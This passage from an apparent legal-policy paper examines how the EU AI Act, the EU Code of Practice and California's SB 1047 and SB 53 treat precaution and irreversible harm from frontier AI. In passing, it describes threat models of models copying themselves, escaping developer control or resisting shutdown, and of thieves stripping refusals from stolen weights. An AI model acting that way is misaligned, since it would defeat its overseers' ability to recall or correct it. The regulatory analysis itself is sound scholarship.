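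Elsewhere, the Act treats disruptions as grave without requiring them to be permanent. Under Recital 33, which helps explain when police may use live facial recognition, a "serious disruption" of critical infrastructure can create an imminent threat to life. According to Recital 55, safety software for water, gas, electricity and road traffic is high-risk because its failure may endanger lives on a large scale and cause "appreciable disruptions" to ordinary life. So the risk of a temporary blackout is enough to justify rules in advance, even though the blackout itself may not count as a serious incident. The drafters may have wanted to spare the authorities a report on every outage, but the word "serious" alone could have done that.

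The definition does apply to the most capable models, but only through incident reporting. Recital 115 says that providers of models with systemic risk should keep track of serious incidents and report them, and Article 55 makes this a duty. The definition doesn't quite fit that duty, since Article 3(49) describes incidents involving AI systems and Article 55 applies to providers of models. In the frontier rules, irreversibility matters only after the damage has happened, when it limits what a company has to report.

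### The rules for the most capable models

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Recital 52 uses the same two factors to explain which systems are high-risk. Neither mentions whether the harm is reversible.

Two AI models could each have a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss that economists value at €1 billion. One would knock out payment systems for a week, after which everything would work again. The other would release a new crop disease that nobody could eradicate. If severity means the size of the loss, the two risks are equal. Someone who cared about irreversibility would worry more about the crop disease, because learning more about it later would help little. An official could also treat the crop disease as the greater risk by counting permanence as part of severity, as Resnik does, but Article 3(2) does not require this.

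The definition in Article 3(2) is also hard to use when nobody knows the probability. Some experts may put the chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon at one in ten, and others at one in a million. Article 3(2) has no equivalent of the rule in Principle 15 that such disagreement is no reason for delay.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by scale and does not require the harm to be lasting. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

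Several of the risks listed in Recital 110 could be irreversible. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that do not do what people want. A model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers, for example, would be very hard to recall. But the list also includes discriminatory content, disinformation, threats to privacy and disruptions of critical sectors, and it does not prioritize lasting harms. The list is therefore difficult to count as an implied use of irreversibility, which would require most of the listed risks to be irreversible.

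#### A presumption based on computing power

The test for classifying a model as presenting systemic risk does not involve irreversibility either. A model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. The criteria mentioned in recital 111 are the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools the model can use. These criteria measure how powerful and widespread a model is, not what damage it might do or how long the damage would last.

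The presumption is nevertheless the part of the Act that most resembles the precautionary principle. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The European Union still based the extra duties on a figure that a developer can calculate beforehand, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and left the developer to show that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. On Preston's reading of the precautionary principle, the burden of proof also moves to the developer, but only where there is a scientifically plausible threat of serious or irreversible damage.

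#### What the provider then has to do

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate the model particularly before first placing it on the market. Irreversibility affects these duties only through the definition of a serious incident. A provider that feared a permanent catastrophe would have the same four duties as one that feared a bad but temporary outage, although it would presumably have to do more to mitigate the risk.

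Two recitals come close to discussing irreversibility. Recital 115 asks providers to guard against leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model, which are hard to undo because a stolen file can be copied without limit. Recital 112 says that after an open-source release, the measures needed to comply with the Act "may be more difficult to implement". A developer cannot recall copies of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good argument from irreversibility, but the recital uses it only to explain why the AI Office should learn about such models early. It does not call for stricter safeguards before an open release.

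The Act also starts to apply rather late for a law about irreversible harm, since a model that escaped its developer's control during testing could be just as hard to recall as one on sale. Under recital 97, the obligations for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market, and the definition should not cover models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. This cutoff is not absolute, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must protect it throughout its life cycle, according to recital 115.

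### Is the Act precautionary in another sense?

Scholars disagree about this, partly because they don't all mean the same thing by precaution. Teichmann reads the Act as reconciling precaution with proportionality. Proportionality is explicit in recital 26, which calls for a "proportionate and effective" set of rules, and recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. Precaution has to be inferred from features such as checks before sale and the presumption about large models. The checks are weak evidence, because EU law also requires them for lifts and gas appliances, whose dangers engineers have long understood. The presumption is better evidence. Teichmann's reading fits the EU version of the principle, in which proportionality was always part of precaution, but it doesn't involve Rio's "serious or irreversible damage" test.

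Ebers criticises the Act for its thin evidence base, as do Grozdanovski and De Cooman. The recitals give this criticism some support. Under Recital 52, classification depends on the severity and probability of harm, yet the recitals on particular uses contain no estimates of either. For instance, they state that hiring software "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", but not how often it does. Recitals don't usually include statistics, so this omission proves little by itself. If the criticism is right, though, it counts against calling the Act an application of the EU's precautionary principle, because the Commission's guidelines and the *Alpharma* judgment both require a scientific assessment before anyone relies on that principle.

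Recital 44 is the one place in the Act where scientific doubt leads directly to a ban. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of software that claims to recognise emotions, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The Act bans such software at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The doubt here is about whether the software works, while in Rio's test it is about whether the harm will happen. No further research is needed to see that an employer who disciplines staff because a camera misread their faces is treating them unfairly.

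The Act's bans, its presumption about large models and the deeming clause in Article 7 put the burden on companies before anyone has proved harm in the particular case, so critics who call the whole Act precautionary can cite them. But the Act falls far short of requiring a regulator's approval before anything goes on sale. Recital 125 leaves most providers of the listed high-risk systems to assess their own compliance, with an exception for biometrics. Recital 25 excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research. Recital 130 lets authorities allow an unchecked system onto the market in exceptional cases, because getting a new technology quickly may be crucial for health and safety.

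Writers who want more precaution have the stronger case on frontier models. The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, but it doesn't tell them or the AI Office what to do when nobody can estimate the probability, or whether a permanent harm deserves more care than a temporary one of the same size. The 2026 amendments addressed neither question. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

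One more sentence in Article 55 could fill the gap by stating that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to postpone mitigation. The legislators instead left much of the detail to codes of practice, which, under recital 116, should identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out specific measures against them.

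## The EU Code of Practice names both precaution and irreversibility

The Commission published the final code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It has a recital headed "Precautionary Principle" and an appendix criterion headed "Difficult or impossible to reverse". Together they cover much of the Rio test, but neither refers to the other. The recital concerns gaps in the science about any kind of harm, while the criterion covers lasting harm whether or not the science is uncertain.

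### What the Code is and who has signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has transparency and copyright chapters for all providers of general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter only for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted that chapter over nine months. In their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

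Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. A company that signs is still not fully protected, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among the Code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

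Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. As of late 2026, it has had that power for only four months. The drafters had also worried about whether the AI Office could do the job, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

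The Code has its own recitals, which state what signatories "recognise", followed by commitments and measures, which state what they "will" do. A recital in the Code has even less legal force than one in the Act, because it guides the interpretation of a voluntary document.

### Recital (g): precaution without a trigger

In recital (g), signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where missing or poor data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. They also accept that they should consider current adoption rates and the direction of research and development when identifying systemic risks.

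Suppose a few thousand people use a new model as a companion, and some of them stop seeing their friends. The studies are small and contradict each other. Under recital (g), the provider should consider not only the present effects but also that the number of users is doubling every three months and that the next version will be a much better companion. If it looked only at the present, it might decide that the problem is too minor to list.

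Recital (g) contains the uncertainty element of the Rio formula in slightly different words. It also contains the threat element, because it concerns systemic risks, which by definition have a significant impact on the EU market. That definition sets a minimum size for the impact but doesn't require the harm to last. Recital (g) would still apply if the lonely users in the example all recovered within a year.

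Recital (g) also differs in consequence from Principle 15, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. The recital only affects which evidence a provider considers when listing risks, so a provider could follow it fully and still postpone every safeguard until the data improved.

In both respects the recital is closer to the Commission's 2000 guidelines, which also start from an incomplete scientific evaluation and have no "serious or irreversible" trigger. But those guidelines were for public authorities, while under the Code companies apply the principle to their own products. Extrapolation also goes some way beyond the evidence that EU judges have accepted. The court in *Alpharma* ruled out "mere conjecture". A steady rise in measured test scores is clearly more than conjecture, but a forecast of what a model will do two generations from now may not be.

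Most of the Code's precaution is in measures that don't use the word "precaution". Under Measure 4.1, signatories set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, usually as tiers of model capability, and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty, such as the chance that testers missed some of what the model can do or that users will get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

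This is stricter than Rio, because uncertainty counts against going ahead and the provider has to justify its decision. It resembles the shift in the burden of proof that Preston described in *Telstra*. A large difference is that the provider also writes the standard it has to meet. Neither measure mentions irreversibility.

### Irreversibility as a contributing characteristic

The reversibility criterion is in Appendix 1.2, which describes the nature of systemic risks. A risk meets the criterion if it creates persistent changes that are permanent or need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This definition is almost exactly Preston's definition of irreversible harm, and is far better than anything in the AI Act.

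But the appendix lists irreversibility as one of six contributing characteristics, separate from the three essential ones. The essential ones repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that use the model.

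Being hard to reverse is one of six contributing characteristics. The others are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, develops fast, sets off further risks, and lets a few people cause disproportionate damage. The Code does not specify how much weight a contributing characteristic carries. On the natural reading, a risk is systemic if and only if it has all three essential characteristics, regardless of how hard the harm would be to reverse.

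Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to identify four specified risks as systemic, whatever their characteristics, so it doesn't need to consider their reversibility. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the signatory compiles a list of candidates, analyses their relevant characteristics, such as their nature, sources and reversibility, and decides on that basis which ones are systemic.

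Under recital (i), a provider unsure how to read the appendix should look to the probability and severity of the harm and to the Act's definition of systemic risk. None of these mentions reversibility, so it is unclear whether permanence counts as part of severity. Probability is also a poor guide in the cases recital (g) covers, where nobody can estimate it well.

### An example: stolen model weights

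A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Suppose a company builds a model that can work out who wrote an anonymous post by comparing it with millions of other texts. The company's service refuses such requests, but thieves who copied the weights could strip out the refusals and publish the names behind hundreds of thousands of anonymous accounts, some of which belong to people hiding from violent partners. The company could not get the copies back or restore the victims' anonymity.

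The company first lists candidate risks. The Code gives privacy as one example of what could be at risk, so the company includes mass unmasking.

It then analyses the risk. The theft counts as a source of risk because the Code's list of sources includes vulnerability to "model leakage/theft". Three contributing characteristics are present, since the harm is hard to reverse, it would happen fast, and a handful of thieves could cause it. Two of the essential characteristics also seem fairly clearly present, if only the most advanced models can unmask people this way and the effect on fundamental rights is large. The third is arguable, because criminals passing a file around are not obviously part of a value chain.

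Finally, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. The permanence of the harm makes a cautious answer easier to defend and might decide the arguable point. But if older models that anyone can download were just as good at unmasking people, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the permanence of the harm could not make it systemic. If the thieves wanted help with a biological weapon instead, the company would have to identify the risk as systemic whether or not the harm was reversible.

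The Code does not use the criterion after that. Under Measure 3.4, the company estimates probability and severity, perhaps as "unlikely" and "high", and then applies its acceptance criteria.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them, and exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Those limits make sense because nobody can take back published weights. One safeguard suggested in Measure 5.1 is to widen access in stages and not release the weights at first, so that the provider can still stop. These are sensible ways to handle an irreversible step, though the Code does not give irreversibility as the reason for them.

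If the theft happened, the company would normally have five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement. Measure 9.3 sets the shortest deadline, two days, for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, in the words of Article 3(49). Death is also irreversible but has a ten-day deadline, so irreversible harms don't consistently get shorter deadlines either.

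### How the passages changed between drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that draft described the nature of systemic risk in terms of who drives the risk, how fast and how visibly it develops, how it plays out, and the ratio of probability to severity. Reversibility is not in the summary, so it was probably added in the second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024. The precaution recital was in place by then too.

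| Version | Precaution recital | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cites Article 191; signatories "will take" trends into account | "Irreversibility", one of four considerations about the nature of risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Same citation and same verb | "Difficult or impossible to reverse", one of six unranked considerations |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Has a heading but no longer cites Article 191; trends "should be taken into account" | Fuller definition; one of six contributing characteristics, separate from three essential ones |

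In the final text, the precaution recital is more prominent but slightly weaker. It no longer cites Article 191, which probably matters little because that article doesn't define the principle and covers only environmental policy. The reversibility criterion now has a usable definition, but the text also makes clear that the criterion isn't essential.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that its drafters used irreversibility, among other considerations, to choose the risks that every signatory must address. Providers don't apply irreversibility to that mandatory list themselves. This is at best a partial, implied use of irreversibility, since a biological attack or a model that has escaped control could do permanent damage, but many cyberattacks are over once engineers restore the systems.

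The drafts also contained three passages that came closer to Rio than anything in the final text. One was a drafting principle that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The second draft gave the example of a provider that must either mitigate a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate" that it is extremely unlikely. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, kept the principle in its introduction but dropped the example. The principle described how the drafters worked and would not have bound signatories.

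A recital in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also called for more thorough assessment and mitigation when there was greater uncertainty about a model. The proportionality recital in the final Code mentions only the size of the risk, although the safety margin in Measure 4.1 partly serves the same purpose.

The last was a proposal, in an appendix to the third draft, for emergency updates to the Code "to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm". Irreversibility would have been a real trigger here, but a narrow one, since the harm also had to be large and imminent, and an imminent threat usually leaves less room for scientific doubt. The drafters had not worked out who would issue the updates, and asked for suggestions. The final chapter has no such appendix. In their July statement, the drafters asked the Commission to allow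 emergency updates in "very rare and exceptional cases", but no longer mentioned irreversible harm.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

Most of the objections concerned the choice of risks, which is what both passages affect. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that effort spent on the draft's risk categories would leave too little for risks "more grounded in recent evidence". After the third draft, it complained that the drafters had kept two of "the most problematic categories".

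This is in effect an argument against precaution, and it has some force, because a safety team that spends a month on a speculative danger can't spend that month on a documented one. But a new capability has no record of accidents yet, so providers that waited for recent evidence would always start late on new dangers. Recital (g) exists to prevent that delay.

Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that the mandatory list left out too much. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 of the Act mentions discrimination and privacy, yet the third draft left both off the mandatory list. The second draft had included large-scale illegal discrimination. In their notes to the third draft, the drafters explained that some of the risks they had dropped were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the EU's data protection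 regulation dealt with them better. They kept an open list of further risks to avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set" at a time of high uncertainty.

That reply leaves discrimination and privacy to the part of Measure 2.1 where reversibility counts, so a provider that wanted to exclude them would have to consider, among other things, how hard the harm would be to undo. The final Code also expanded its list of risk sources to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious" infringements of fundamental rights. This phrase joins duration and gravity with "and", as Article 3(49) does, but the list is only illustrative, so a serious infringement that soon ended could still count.

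Another complaint was about the amount of work the Code required. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions too complex and inflexible, and said they went beyond the Act. In response to earlier comments, the drafters had already cut some duties, including monitoring models after their retirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but thought this would be an improvement if enough companies adopted the Code.

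### Can a signatory join the two passages?

A provider could read recital (g) and Appendix 1.2 together, because both apply when it identifies systemic risks. Under recital (i), the Code should also be read in a way that serves the aim of assessing and mitigating those risks. So a provider could reasonably list a poorly understood harm more readily if it might be permanent than if it would be temporary. That would be close to Rio's reasoning, but the provider would have to make the connection itself.

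It would have to do so again when deciding whether to release the model. The safety margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which allows a wider margin where the damage would be permanent. But Measure 4.1 does not expressly prevent a provider from using the same margin for a harm that ends when it switches off its servers and for one caused by a copy of the model that it can never get back.

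## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the dispute over acting before a catastrophe

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophes that no AI model had yet caused. It was the first US bill of its kind to pass a legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, and in late August the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

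The final text of SB 1047 does not contain "precaution", "irreversible", "irreparable" or "reversible". People still argued over the bill as a precautionary law because most of its duties applied before anyone had been hurt.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill's trigger was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" that a model would cause or "materially enable". The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to the governor, listed four kinds:

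- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
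- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a model repeating a recipe found in a public library would not have counted.

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" set a threshold based on severity. A cyberattack that destroyed $600 million of power equipment would have qualified even if the utility replaced everything within a year, while the permanent loss of a small county's land records probably would not have. At most, the definition relied on irreversibility partly and by implication, through its references to mass casualties.

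The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. That seems right, because even a tester who has found that a model can break into a substation's controls can only guess what the blackout would cost.

### Duties before training and release

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Nobody was known to have built such a model. The bill also covered expensive modifications of those models. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, could cause a critical harm. It also acknowledged that models above the threshold might be "completely harmless".

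The legislature was trying to regulate a threat it could not confirm. It found that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction. Under the final text, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold by 2027 and every year after, taking account of the scientific literature.

| Duty or sanction | When it applied | What had to be shown first |
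|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, a written safety protocol | Before training | Only that the model would be large enough |
| Testing for critical harm, and reasonable care to put safeguards in place | Before release | Only that the model was large enough |
| Ban on release | At release | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Report of a safety incident to the Attorney General | Within 72 hours of learning of it | An incident that raised the risk of critical harm |
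| Largest civil penalties | After a violation | Actual harm, or an imminent risk to public safety |

SB 1047 went further than the consequence clause of Principle 15 in one way, by specifying the measures and requiring companies to take them. A developer would have had to write its protocol before training began, when there was no model to test and so no evidence about it.

SB 1047 would have made developers do the compliance work but mostly left the burden of proof with the state. A developer would have had to test its own model, hire an outside auditor every year and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. It would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, and it could have submitted the first statement up to 30 days after release. The bill kept the usual rule that whoever brings a case has to prove it, so the Attorney General would have had that burden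 in a lawsuit. Under *Telstra*, by contrast, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once both conditions hold.

The bill also lacked a rule for inconclusive evidence. Suppose a company asks three laboratories whether its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and only one thinks it could. The bill banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk", but did not specify whether disagreement among experts should count for or against finding such a risk. A court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would have considered how rigorously it had investigated the risk and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company that was as careful as its rivals would have had a decent defence, even if none of them knew enough about the risk.

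The bill's shutdown duty came closest to addressing reversibility, since a developer that can switch a model off can stop some kinds of harm before they get worse. But the duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. If thieves took the weights, the developer would have had to report the theft within three days, and shutting down its own copies would not have recovered the stolen ones.

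### Precaution in the drafts and analyses

Earlier versions of the bill used the word "precautions" in its everyday sense. Developers would have had to follow guidance that included the "precautions" of comparable companies, and proposed jury instructions mentioned "precautionary measures" as one sign of a good safety protocol. Both passages were gone by August.

Neither the Assembly committee's analysis nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, mentions the precautionary principle or irreversible harm. The Senate analysis quotes Wiener's call for "basic precautions against serious risks", a phrase that could equally describe ordinary safety rules such as a fire code. California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate* reports that consultants to another committee, Assembly Judiciary, stressed how uncertain the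 behaviour of highly trained models is.

The passage closest to the Rio Declaration's reasoning is from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and both the April and June analyses quote it. The think tank acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the future of AI but argues that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". This is an argument against letting uncertainty delay the law, and it does not depend on whether the harms would last.

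The Assembly staff did have a permanent harm in mind, however. They opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They repeated the phrase when they praised the amended bill. Extinction is irreversible, but it served as a reason for the bill, while the legal trigger remained mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

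The developer's burden also got lighter over successive drafts. In the April version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. If it couldn't, it had to add safeguards, and it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained. This was fairly close to the shifted burden in *Telstra*. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called it a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it hasn't trained. Senate staff answered that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could rule out the danger, and could usually go ahead with safeguards if it could not.

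In June the Assembly committee proposed dropping the ban on training and the exemption that had replaced this determination. Developers would instead have given "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, a term the draft said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This wording resembles Rio's "full scientific certainty", but it stopped the government from demanding certainty that a model was safe, whereas Rio stops a government from demanding certainty that a danger is real before it acts.

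By August the standard was "reasonable care", a familiar term from ordinary negligence law. An annual audit had replaced the committee's plan to require, from 2028, an auditor's certificate before release. Enforcement became stricter in one respect, because earlier versions allowed injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat and the final text did not include that condition.

### Newsom's veto

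In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for "proactive guardrails". But he insisted that any solution be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of where the technology is heading.

These statements are compatible, because someone can refuse to wait for a catastrophe and still wait for evidence. A town that keeps people living below a dam until engineers finish their calculations is waiting for evidence, but it is still taking a risk. Rio's rule is about that kind of delay. Newsom's first statement is precautionary in the loose sense that nearly every safety rule is, but it doesn't commit him to acting while the science is unsettled.

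Newsom's demand for analysis resembles the scientific evaluation that EU law requires. But an EU authority only has to evaluate the available evidence, and may then act despite the gaps. Newsom did not specify how complete his analysis had to be, and a study of a technology's trajectory is never really finished. If a governor could always ask for another year of data, the demand would become the excuse for delay that the Rio Declaration was meant to remove.

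Newsom also objected on grounds that had little to do with scientific doubt. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he feared the bill would create a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. These objections concern the choice of measure, which the Rio Declaration leaves open. His concern that small models could also be dangerous is hardly an objection to too much precaution.

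On balance, the veto looks more like a demand for evaluation first than a rejection of precaution. Newsom's next steps support this reading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. A state working group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations.

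A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma". It quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might "even make mitigation impossible". The choice depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. An extra year of study would do little damage if the state could repair whatever happened in the meantime, but otherwise it might do more harm than a clumsy law.

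### The argument over the label

Critics who call a technology law "precautionary" often mean that it makes companies prove safety before they may act. Supporters of "permissionless innovation", the view that new technologies should be legal by default until someone shows serious harm, call the opposite approach the precautionary principle. SB 1047 does not fit this sense of "precautionary" very well. Assembly staff pointed out that the bill would not have created a state licensing regime or banned models above a certain size.

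*Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's comparison of California and the EU for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, uses the word "precautionary" only once, in the phrase "precautionary measure against 'extreme' risks", and never names the precautionary principle. Some of its description of SB 1047 fits an earlier draft better than the final bill. For example, it includes the Frontier Model Division, an oversight office that the legislature had removed by August.

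Their main argument nevertheless directly challenges precaution. They hold that binding law is for harms that are "known and unavoidable", and that the costs of inaction in California were unclear. On that view, uncertainty is nearly always a reason to wait. They add that existing law already covers the dangers, since building a nuclear bomb is illegal whether or not the builder consults a chatbot, and the real obstacle is getting the fissile material. This argument is persuasive for nuclear bombs but much weaker for cyberattacks, where knowledge is most of what an attacker needs, and a criminal penalty after mass casualties comes too late to prevent them.

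Other opponents disputed the evidence of danger. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. According to Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. These criticisms resemble the EU courts' objection to "mere conjecture", and they would have been strong if the fear of catastrophe had been based on films.

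The Senate staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatures show that a good part of the field takes the danger seriously, which meets half of Preston's plausibility standard, but they don't show that the reasoning is rigorous. Better evidence in the same analysis comes from METR, a non-profit that had done early safety testing on some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. METR said it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. That falls well short of proof, but it is based on tests and concerns the next generation of models, the ones the bill covered.

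Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*, so he was not arguing that the state should act despite weak evidence. In a 2024 statement from his office, he also urged the state to act "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi played down the bill's burden, writing that it mainly required anyone spending $100 million on a model to "create, publish and abide by" a safety plan.

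SB 1047's computing threshold can fairly be called precautionary, because it would have imposed duties on models whose dangers nobody could yet measure. The term does not fit well with the bill's ban on release, which relied on the standards of unreasonable risk and reasonable care, much as the law already does for companies that sell ordinary products.

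## California's SB 53 leaves out its expert report's warning of irreversible harm

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The experts who advised him between the veto and the signing warned that powerful AI could do irreversible harm. The legislature copied the principle that appeared above this warning into the new act but left out the warning. The words "irreversible", "irreparable" and "reversible" do not appear in the act's findings, its definitions or the developers' duties to publish and report.

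The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) relies mainly on transparency. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about certain incidents. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A test of irreversibility would therefore have had less effect in SB 53 than in SB 1047, but it could still have affected which risks a company assesses and which incidents it reports.

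### The warning under the first principle

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for state officials without arguing for or against any bill. Fei-Fei Li and two other experts chosen by Newsom led the work. The final version came out on 17 June 2025, after more than 60 comments on the March draft.

The expert report's first principle is that targeted interventions "should balance the technology's benefits and material risks". The text beneath it lists possible benefits in fields from agriculture to transport, then says that without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms".

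The report's wording differs from Rio's "serious or irreversible". In the report, irreversible harms are a subset of severe ones, so a small permanent loss would not count. "Potentially" also adds doubt about whether the damage would last to the doubt about whether it would happen. The report doesn't define "irreversible" or list the harms it means, though a biological attack and a model that has escaped control are the obvious candidates.

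The introduction repeats the warning and gets closer to Rio's reasoning. It then says that experts disagree on how probable these risks are, but that California will "nonetheless" need ways of governing AI that recognise the importance of early design choices. The passage combines a threat of irreversible harm, scientific disagreement and a decision to act anyway. The decision is vague, however, and doesn't rule out postponing any particular measure because of the disagreement.

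Bommasani and colleagues are more definite about disclosure. They want the state to strengthen transparency now, even where causal links to possible outcomes "are not fully definitive". This is the Rio Declaration's rule that scientific uncertainty should not delay action, applied to one kind of measure. Precaution is easy to justify here, because a company that publishes a safety plan for a danger that never arrives loses only some staff time and perhaps a little secrecy. A legislator could support stronger disclosure rules without believing that any of the harms would be permanent.

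### Evidence about harms that have not happened

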